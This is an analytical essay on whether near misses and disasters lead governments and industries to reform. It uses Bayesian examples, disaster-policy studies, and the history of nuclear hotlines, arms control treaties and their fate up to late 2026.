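Southwest Airlines flight 1455 shows how a danger can go unrecognised. On 5 March 2000 the aircraft came in steeply and fast to land at Burbank, California. It broke through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots called this kind of approach a "slam dunk". It had worked before, even on Burbank's fairly short runway, and each safe landing made it seem more normal.

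Even a full count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Madsen and his colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four American airports. Aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta, eight at Kennedy airport in New York, six at Minneapolis–St Paul and five at Memphis, and no aircraft collided on the taxiways. The rate per 100,000 times that aircraft came near each other was about 5 at Kennedy, 8 at Atlanta, 9 at Minneapolis and 30 at Memphis. Memphis may have been the most dangerous, or its pilots and controllers may have been the most skilled at moving aircraft close together. With only five events there, chance could also explain much of the difference.

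### When is it reasonable to feel safer?

Whether a harmless near miss should reassure anyone depends on what it reveals about the system. Suppose an inspector thinks a safety system is equally likely to be sound or fragile. In a sound system, dangerous incidents occur in 10 per cent of years, and 1 per cent of those incidents become disasters. In a fragile system, they occur in 30 per cent of years, and half become disasters.

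The inspector now observes a year with one harmless incident. The probability of such a year is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099 if the system is sound and 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 if it is fragile. The inspector should therefore raise the chance that the system is fragile from 50 per cent to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.099), or about 60 per cent, even though nobody was hurt.

Suppose instead that the inspector already knows how often incidents occur, and that they are equally frequent whether or not the system is fragile. Hurricanes, for example, don't hit badly built houses more often than well-built ones. Only the outcomes then provide evidence about fragility. A single harmless incident lowers the chance of fragility to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.99), or about 34 per cent. Five harmless incidents lower it to 0.50^5 / (0.50^5 + 0.99^5), or about 3 per cent. A homeowner whose house has survived five hurricanes has good reason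 to feel safer, provided future storms are no worse.

Both calculations use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability using new evidence. In this example, a fragile system has incidents three times as often as a sound one, but a sound system is only about twice as likely to get through an incident unharmed. If we count both facts, a single harmless incident is evidence of fragility. False warnings of a missile attack come from the warning system itself, so their number is evidence about its quality, unlike the number of hurricanes that hit a house.

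A longer record can change the answer. Suppose the inspector sees five harmless incidents and fifteen quiet years. That number of incidents is about 5.6 times as likely if the system is fragile, but it is about 30 times as likely that all five would be harmless if the system is sound. The chance that the system is fragile therefore falls to about 16 per cent. Two well-informed people could disagree about the same near miss because they are considering different periods or have different views about where the incidents come from.

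A low chance of fragility can still leave a serious risk. The homeowner in the second calculation faces about a 2.6 per cent chance that the next hurricane destroys the house, and more than half of that comes from the remaining 3 per cent chance that the house is fragile. The reassuring calculation is also less convincing when a disaster would have killed the people doing the counting, because they could only have observed a record of survival.

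This helps explain why Tinsley and her colleagues think some people are wrong to feel reassured. If people already have a reliable figure for the chance of hurricane damage, a lucky escape gives them little reason to act as if it were lower. The homeowner, by contrast, didn't know at first whether the house was sound, and so learned something from each storm.

### Do governments reform after natural disasters?

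The main statistical studies of governments cover actual disasters rather than near misses. They are still relevant, because a near miss is unlikely to prompt more reform than a disaster would. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries that suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters later reformed more than others.

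They measured reform using the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan from 2005 under which governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and emergency preparation. For 85 countries, they calculated how much the average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared these changes with the disasters each country had suffered in the first period, relative to its own history in a database of 10,976 events since 1970.

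The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. The result was similar whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses, and whether they compared recent disasters with the past ten years or the past forty. Most countries reported progress, with 63 of the 85 raising their scores, but countries with unusually bad disasters did not raise theirs more than the others.

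Japan and Chile are both rich countries that had unusually large economic losses. Chile's disaster policy score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase in the sample, while Japan's did not change, despite the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. Yet Japan shut down its reactors and created a new nuclear regulator after Fukushima, so a general disaster policy score can stay the same despite a major reform of one industry. Governments also score themselves, and the study covers only a few years. Other researchers combined data on disasters with measures of governance and aid, and found some association between disasters and reform. The safest reading is that severe disasters may lead to general reform, but not reliably.

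*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Of these measures, 47 per cent, such as flood defences after a flood, dealt with the same kind of hazard that had recently struck the region. Only 17 per cent prepared for a different kind of disaster, and 16 per cent improved preparedness in general.

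In the simplest comparison, cities with more frequent disasters took more measures against the same hazard (a regression coefficient of 0.62) but fewer against other hazards (−0.23). Cities with larger economic losses took more measures overall (0.59), while deaths had no significant effect. After adjustment for city size, political stability and how recently the disasters had happened, frequent disasters no longer went with more measures against the same hazard, but they still went with fewer against other hazards. Larger cities and cities in stable countries took more measures regardless of their disasters, and recent disasters prompted more action than older ones. Some cities may therefore prepare for a repeat of the last disaster at the expense of preparing for a different one.

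Severe disasters may even slow some kinds of prevention. *Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) studied the windstorms that struck Western Europe in 1990. Public concern rose in the countries most exposed to the storms, but over the following decade these countries were slower than the others to pass laws to limit climate change. An earlier version, *The impact of climate disasters on climate action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025), cites research in which unexpected disasters raised public concern without changing policymakers' attitudes. The windstorm result comes from one group of storms in a few countries, and much else changed in Western Europe in the 1990s, including the reunification of Germany. But it is consistent with the early response of the US Congress to COVID-19, when attention rose sharply but prevention did not follow.

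Thomas Birkland's work on the US Congress offers one explanation for why attention leads to prevention in some fields and not in others. In his model, as set out in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the attention an event receives depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spreads, how many groups speak up, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. According to a summary of his book, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, debate after earthquakes centred on reducing future damage, while debate after hurricanes centred on relief for victims. Birkland attributes the difference to a larger and more united group of people pressing for earthquake safety. These people often knew of dangers that the public did not. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland notes that professionals knew about the earthquake threat outside California, in areas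 such as Memphis, while public awareness there was considerably lower.

Visible damage also mattered. According to a description of Birkland's book, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress, while Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results. The contrast is partly due to studying Congress, since much of the reform after Three Mile Island came from the utilities themselves.

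### How far do these findings apply to rival states?

Several crises between nuclear powers fit the distinction between reassuring and alarming near misses. Kennedy and Khrushchev saw the missile crisis as a war that had almost happened, and they set up the hotline afterwards. American officials could treat the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as proof that their checks worked, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on new safeguards in response. Nor did India and Pakistan after May 2025, which both treated as a victory.

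But these cases are much weaker evidence than an experiment. Tinsley and her colleagues could compare reactions to different kinds of near miss while holding other things constant, whereas governments choose their own interpretation and often have political reasons for it. A government that does not want to be bound by an agreement has a reason to describe a near miss as a success. Its opposition to reform may then cause its confidence, rather than result from it.

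The findings on airlines suggest that learning should be especially difficult for nuclear powers. Airlines learned from near misses of a kind that had already caused accidents, but no false alarm has caused a nuclear war. The best-known false alarms also had different causes, so one gave little warning of the next. But collisions between warships were frequent and similar, and the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent them within two years of a fatal one.

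Rival states also differ from householders and cities in that their precautions can provoke a response. A family that takes a hurricane seriously can leave or buy insurance without making the hurricane worse. A government that takes a nuclear crisis seriously may propose a hotline, but it may also build more missiles, as the Soviet Union did after 1962, and its rival may then do the same. Both governments would have learned that they were in danger, yet their responses could leave both less safe. Even when a government wants a safeguard, it usually needs its rival to want one too.

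The results on natural disasters carry over least well. They concern general policies in countries facing familiar hazards, where prevention can mean rebuilding whole districts. A teletype line between two capitals was far cheaper, and a war between the superpowers would have been far worse than any flood in the data. The finding that severity alone is a poor predictor of reform does seem likely to carry over, but there have been too few nuclear crises to test it with the methods that work for 85 countries or 549 cities.

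Governments also lack the records that make learning possible in aviation. The inspector in the example could see every incident, but no government knows how many close calls its rivals have had. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that the United States normally declassifies documents after 25 years, while other nuclear powers are less open, so researchers probably undercount those countries' close calls. If historians find another false alarm from the 1960s in an American archive, that isn't evidence that American warning systems were worse than Soviet ones.

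## What had to be in place, and how fast did reform come?

The historical cases differ in how quickly governments and industries acted, and in what they already had in place when they did.

### From event to agreement to operation

The table counts the days from each event to the agreement or founding that followed, and then to the day the arrangement took effect or began work. The count starts at the end of a long crisis or outbreak, except for COVID-19, where it starts when the WHO declared an emergency. Some events in the table may not have caused the reform that followed. The causal link is strong for the hotline and the Chernobyl conventions, but weak for the crash at Thule and the Indian exercise Brasstacks.

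| Event | Arrangement | Days from event to agreement | Days from agreement to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of TWA flight 514, 1974 | Aviation reporting programme | about 150 | about 340 (NASA's system) |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 153 | 31 and 153 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 235 | 71 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | about 260 | under a year |
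| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited test ban | 281 | 66 |
| *Ark Royal* collision, 1970 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 563 | 0 |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations | 688 | 753 |
| Brasstacks, 1987 | Agreement on nuclear facilities | 696 | 1,096 (first exchange of lists) |
| Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 853 | 473 |
| Thule crash, 1968 | US–Soviet accidents agreement | 1,348 | 0 |
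| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 1,937 | not yet in force |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Joint warning centre in Moscow | about 1,960 | never opened |

Most of the arrangements adopted within a year of a scare had been in preparation for much longer, so the scares mostly shortened the last stage. The hotline took five years from the first serious proposal, and the test ban took eight. The IAEA had circulated model agreements on accidents 19 years before Chernobyl.

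How quickly an agreement was put into practice depended largely on how much the parties still had to do. Two navies could follow new rules from the day they signed them, whereas health ministries had to change laws and set up reporting offices. Some agreements were never put into practice. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, noted that India and Pakistan had not carried out the measures linked to their 1999 Lahore meeting when war broke out at Kargil a few months later.

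The table also leaves out events that were not followed by an agreement, such as the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, India's stray missile of 2022 and the fighting of May 2025. Averaging the intervals would therefore make reform look faster and more certain than it is.

### A draft and a forum

People who compare these cases tend to explain quick reform by the same few conditions. The parties already had a draft and a forum they trusted, agreed on what had caused the event, and had both suffered or been afraid. These explanations also cite leaders who were personally frightened and a remedy that was cheap and needed little inspection. A condition is not necessary if reform sometimes came without it, and not sufficient if it was sometimes present and no reform followed.

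An existing draft is the precondition with the best record. The test ban, the Chernobyl conventions and the revised health regulations all grew out of texts or negotiations that predated the event. The American navy had no agreed text when it proposed talks with the Soviet navy in 1968. Those talks took 18 months once the *Ark Royal* collision had persuaded the Soviet side to take part. But drafts often sit unused. The hotline proposal made no progress for four years, and India and Pakistan did not act on the idea of a nuclear accidents agreement until eight years after Lahore. The joint warning centre in Moscow never opened, despite a signed agreement.

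A trusted forum also helped. In 1986 the Soviet Union would probably have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments, and Western governments might not have trusted one called in Moscow. But both sides already belonged to the IAEA, which had lawyers and nuclear experts on its staff. Creating a forum from nothing can take years, but governments sometimes do it faster. In 1996 governments frustrated with the UN's deadlocked disarmament talks started their own negotiations on landmines, and they signed a ban 14 months later. They moved quickly partly because the most reluctant governments, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out.

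Fukushima shows that having a forum is not enough to produce reform. The IAEA was at least as experienced in 2011 as in 1986, and its members had worked together for longer, yet they refused to accept new binding rules. Governments also had a forum in the WHO after COVID-19, but they needed more than five years to reach an agreement.

### Agreement on the cause, and harm on both sides

Knowing who or what caused an event seems to matter less than one might expect. It helped after Chernobyl, where the fallout had only one possible source. Disputes over the origin of COVID-19 soured relations between China and other governments just as they needed to cooperate. But no agreement followed in two cases where the cause was clear. India admitted within two days that it had fired the missile in 2022, and engineers traced the false alarms of June 1980 to a particular chip. Knowing the cause probably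 matters most when an agreement would require somebody to accept blame or pay compensation. The hotline required neither, so Kennedy and Khrushchev could agree on it without settling who had caused the missile crisis.

Shared harm explains more. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe and led to two conventions in five months, while Three Mile Island, which harmed nobody abroad, led to none. The Soviet navy became interested in rules for encounters at sea only after its ships began operating far from home.

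COVID-19 is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it harmed every country, yet the agreement that followed was one of the slowest in the table. Countries would not share the cost of the remedy equally. India and Pakistan both suffered losses in their May 2025 conflict, and both claimed to have won. Harm on both sides seems to lead to agreement only if both governments think the particular remedy on offer would leave them better off.

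Good relations are another plausible condition. An analysis in the American defence publication War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in both tense and better periods. The Chernobyl conventions and the 1987 risk reduction centres support this, since the superpowers were still rivals. But India and Pakistan signed most of their agreements when relations were improving, as did the United States and China. For those two pairs, improving relations predicted agreements better than the severity of the last crisis did.

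### Frightened leaders

Some political scientists put more weight on what leaders felt. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that leaders of new nuclear powers at first use their weapons to threaten rivals, and stop after a crisis makes them fear that nuclear war is imminent. He bases this on experiments in which frightening images made people take fewer risks. In his account, fear has this effect only on people who think they have some, but not complete, control over the danger, because people who believe that nothing can be done have no reason to become more careful.

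Cohen's main cases are Khrushchev in 1962, Mao Zedong in 1969 and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in 2002. Khrushchev said in December 1962 that it would have been "insane not to have been scared". After the fighting on the Chinese–Soviet border, Mao feared a Soviet nuclear attack, and China's leaders left Beijing. The theory could also explain why the Berlin crises did not lead to reform, since Cohen finds no sign that Khrushchev feared imminent war during them. Miller similarly describes the officials who designed the hotline as frightened survivors who wanted more control over escalation.

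Fear is difficult to measure, as Cohen concedes. Leaders may exaggerate it afterwards to look responsible, or hide it to look strong. In Pakistan's case, the United States was also pressing Musharraf to restrain militants in Kashmir. Deaths in the conflict there rose from about 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell almost to their pre-1990 level by 2012. Cohen attributes the change to Musharraf's fear because Pakistan made few real concessions to American pressure. The 2003 ceasefire and a change of government in India may also have contributed.

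Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, read the same crisis differently, reporting that India and Pakistan drew "different and exaggerated lessons" from it. Indian officials concluded that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policy, which eventually led to plans for a faster, limited attack. Pakistani officials concluded that their own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. If so, a frightening crisis made each side more confident in its own methods. The talks of 2004 to 2007 produced safeguards, but these did not prevent the fighting of May 2025, by which time both countries had different leaders.

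*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) gives a reason to expect such mixed results. Nye found that the superpowers had learned to different degrees in five areas: how destructive the weapons were, how to keep control of them, how to stop them spreading, how to keep the arms race stable and how to structure their forces. The hotline and the accidents agreement belong to the second area, control. Both governments could learn about control in 1962 and still go on building warheads, because that belonged to another area, where they had not changed their minds.

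Fear was not always necessary either. After Three Mile Island, American utility executives feared for their business more than their lives, and in 1971 SALT negotiators agreed on reporting accidents without anyone needing to be frightened.

### Low cost and the trouble with inspection

Sceptics of arms control say that rivals agree to limit only what they do not care about. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". The faster agreements in the table mostly support this view. The hotline limited no weapons, the test ban still allowed underground testing, and the Chernobyl conventions let governments run their reactors as they liked. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an exception, because it was set up quickly and gave outsiders real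 influence over each company. The INF Treaty of 1987 is a slower exception. The superpowers agreed to destroy missiles they valued, but they did so four years after the 1983 war scare and under a new Soviet leader.

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, concluded that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders are thinking years ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. He found that relative advantage mattered more than the size of the sacrifice. One of his three cases failed: in July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory, and Soviet leaders rejected it within two weeks. The second, a pause in nuclear testing, lasted only from 1958 to 1961. The third was a lasting success. Between 1964 and 1966 the superpowers agreed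 on how NATO could share control of nuclear weapons without giving West Germany its own, which cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspection can make cheating hard to hide, but it can also give one side an advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this problem, in which one state may secretly build weapons and another watches for them. Let S be the total that both states gain by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the largest reward that one state can offer the other for keeping the agreement. Each attempt to build the weapons costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the cheater than having no agreement. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, an agreement without inspectors can hold only if

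[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is a cheater's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so the agreement holds if the other state detects at least a third of failed attempts. If spies and satellites detect only a fifth, the expected loss is 2.8, which is too small to deter cheating. Inspectors might raise the detection rate to a half and the expected loss to 5.5, but they would also see where the inspected state keeps its forces and how it protects them. If that knowledge would help the other state win a war, the inspected state is safer refusing inspections.

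Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. The powers could not agree to limit aircraft or armies, because only inspectors could have told a bomber factory from a civilian one. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how few military supplies the country had. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors although it had dismantled its weapons programmes. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons.

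The superpowers worked around the problem in the INF Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections and a sensor at the factory gate that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this dilemma helps explain arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. It also fits most of the safeguards in the table. A state could tell without inspectors if its rival ignored the hotline, tested a bomb in the air or crossed a warship's path. But some reforms do involve close inspection. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends inspectors deep into each plant, which utilities could accept because other companies were not planning to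 attack them.

### Institutions built without a near-catastrophe

Several important institutions were created without a scare to prompt them. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, after a year of joint research there. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, sets aside disputes over territory, and lets each of these countries inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union was then resisting inspections on its own soil of tremors that might have been nuclear tests, but it accepted inspections in Antarctica because it had no military secrets there to protect. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had yet stationed any. Both treaties banned things that governments did not yet have and might otherwise have entered an expensive race to get.

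Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. It came from a trade of nuclear technology for oversight. In a television interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Joseph Nye explained that the United States hoped to persuade other countries to use exported nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes, and to keep some leverage over them. Countries that wanted reactors had a reason to accept oversight without being frightened into it. By contrast, the UN talks on international control of atomic energy began in 1946, within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and failed. Even Hiroshima was not enough to bring about an agreement when one side had the bomb and the other was racing to build it.

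The Montreal Protocol lies between these cases and the near-catastrophes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade, though the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The UN Environment Programme organised negotiations, and in March 1985 governments signed a general convention to protect the ozone layer, but it did not limit any chemicals. Two months later British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

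The hole made the danger vivid, and governments already had a convention they could add limits to. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, supported a strong treaty. In September 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the main CFCs by half over about a decade, restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and review the limits as the science improved. They agreed before scientists had settled what caused the hole, which is further evidence that reform doesn't require clear attribution. But the basic theory was already 13 years old, and the companies that had to change could see a way to profit.

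It is hard to tell how much the discovery of the ozone hole contributed. Negotiators were already due to discuss limits, so some protocol was likely. Without the discovery, it might have come later or required smaller cuts.

### What so few cases can prove

A single case can refute the claim that a condition is sufficient or necessary for reform. Fukushima shows that a trusted forum is not enough, and the Antarctic Treaty shows that governments do not need a scare. Showing that a condition makes reform more likely is much harder, because seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the record contains perhaps twenty well-documented events. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that even events grouped together as nuclear crises, such as those over Berlin, the war in Angola and a Soviet submarine base in Cuba in 1970, were too different for a single logic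 to explain.

Lists of conditions drawn only from successes are especially unreliable. Suppose that seven conditions have no effect on reform, and that each is present in 70 per cent of near-catastrophes, independently of the others. The chance that a particular condition appears in all five of a writer's successful cases is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The chance that at least one of the seven does is 1 − (1 − 0.17)^7, or about 72 per cent, so a writer who studied only those five cases would probably mistake an irrelevant condition for a requirement.

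Hindsight also affects how writers describe each case. Historians look for earlier proposals that resemble the final agreement, but nobody looks as hard for proposals that would have addressed the problems behind the false alarm of 1979. Whether a reform was "low cost" is even harder to judge. The hotline seems to fit that description now, but in 1961 the CIA expected it to have political drawbacks. Politicians who reached an agreement are also more likely to be asked afterwards whether they had been afraid.

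Timing is weak evidence too, because arms control agreements are not that rare. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, or roughly three every four years. If they had occurred randomly at a constant rate, any twelve-month period would have had about a 53 per cent chance of containing at least one somewhere in the world. Agreements have been more frequent since 1945, so a crisis in that period could easily have come shortly before one by coincidence.

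Vaynman also proposes a competing explanation, that political upheaval inside a country makes agreement possible. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a new leader makes it only 50 per cent sure, an agreement with strict monitoring may be worth trying. This fits the INF Treaty, which followed Gorbachev's rise and came as scandal and election losses weakened Reagan. It fits the 1963 agreements less well, since the same two leaders were in power before and after the missile crisis.

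A fairer test would record the conditions before anyone knows the outcome. After Chernobyl in April 1986, an observer would have noted an experienced forum, existing guidelines, an obvious cause and harm in many countries. After Fukushima in March 2011, the same observer would have noted a more experienced forum and an equally obvious cause, but little harm abroad, and the only ready proposals were ones governments had already refused.

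## How long have the institutions lasted, and why did some end?

The hotline and the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests have both lasted 63 years, but none of the treaties that later limited the superpowers' missiles survives. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia now have no legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*).

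| Arrangement | Began working | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | The presidents have a secure link, but accounts of its use conflict |
| Ban on atmospheric tests | 1963 | No country has tested in the atmosphere since 1980 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | In force |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Ended in 2002 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1976 | Working |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 1979 | Working |
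| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1988 | Open, with fewer treaties to serve |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Ended in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Stricter supervision of mid-sized US banks | 2010 | Loosened in 2018 |
| New START | 2011 | Expired in 2026 |

### How leaders have used the hotline

Operators tested the hotline every day, but leaders seldom used it. They first used it seriously during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides and exchanged twenty messages. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line as intended, to prevent a misunderstanding. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate.

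Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to warn that unless the fighting stopped within hours, Soviet military action might lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. The danger passed partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted and was ready to stop. Neither government had used the hotline in the weeks before the war, when a message might have helped prevent it.

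Later presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he sent a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nixon used it again in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but the Soviet letter that led the United States to raise its nuclear alert that month came through the Soviet ambassador.

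The two governments kept improving the equipment even when relations were poor. The satellite circuits they agreed on in 1971 began working in 1978, and the facsimile machines agreed on in 1984 began working in 1986, according to the Arms Control Association. IEEE-USA InSight reports that construction work in Europe accidentally cut the original cable a few times, and that in 2008 the operators switched to email on desktop computers.

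### What still worked after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the hardest test of these arrangements since the early 1980s. In November 2024, the day after Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia, reporters asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, about the hotline. According to TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024), he said that the 1963 link was no longer active because the presidents now had a protected channel that could also carry video, and that nobody had used it lately. StratNews Global took the same remarks to mean only that the newer link was not in use. Neither version suggests that Russia would have refused an urgent message, but the two presidents had last spoken by telephone twelve days before the invasion.

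The risk reduction centres did better. On 21 November 2024, a day after Peskov's remarks, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that the INF Treaty would have banned, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia had notified the United States through the centres about half an hour earlier. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, and American satellites would have detected the launch, so the notice reduced the risk of alarm.

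The American and Russian militaries also opened a hotline in March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes near Ukraine. In November, Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* reported that staff tested it twice a day but had used it only once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near important Ukrainian infrastructure. They did not use it when a missile landed in Poland on 15 November 2022 and killed two people. Other channels were open, including calls between the most senior generals, so the hotline's rare use doesn't show that the governments had stopped communicating.

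The Incidents at Sea Agreement remains in force, but its rules have restrained pilots less since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew within about 30 feet of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke the next day.

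The IAEA has had staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine since September 2022, six months after Russian troops seized it. The staff can report shelling and power cuts, but they cannot make either army leave. By contrast, the American reactor operators' institute and the aviation reporting system have never depended on a rival government's cooperation. They have lasted 47 and 50 years, respectively, through changes of government and the loss of public attention.

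### Four treaties that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, because each superpower might otherwise have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended six months later. Bush left because the treaty forbade the defences he wanted against a small attack by a country such as North Korea. He did so even though relations with Russia were fairly good, and he and Vladimir Putin signed a separate agreement to reduce warheads in May 2002.

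The INF Treaty lasted longer, until the United States withdrew in August 2019. In 2014 the United States had accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government could use them to settle the dispute. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles that the treaty would have banned.

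The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, revived Eisenhower's 1955 offer by letting more than thirty countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over some areas, and Russia left the following year. European governments had asked the United States to stay because they had fewer satellites and so valued the flights more. The treaty continues among the remaining members, but it no longer covers the two countries with the largest arsenals.

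New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and Putin and Joe Biden had already used it in 2021. Keeping the limits after February 2026 would have required a new agreement.

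### What has replaced New START

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported no progress in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). It said Moscow had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

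On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) explains that the statement set no limits and contained no steps towards any. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that there was no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

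Woolf had suggested in July that the nuclear powers begin by reissuing such statements, and by November three of them had. But the sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, and five nuclear powers had last endorsed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia. A more hopeful sign is that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump said Chinese officials had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that doing so would be hard for him.

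### Where nuclear testing stands

The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests has held. France and China never signed it, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980. Underground testing continued into the 1990s, and in 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 countries have ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

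In practice, the large nuclear powers have not openly tested nuclear weapons since the 1990s, and only North Korea has done so this century, most recently in 2017. That restraint is now in doubt because both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Trump said Russia and China were already testing in secret, which both countries deny.

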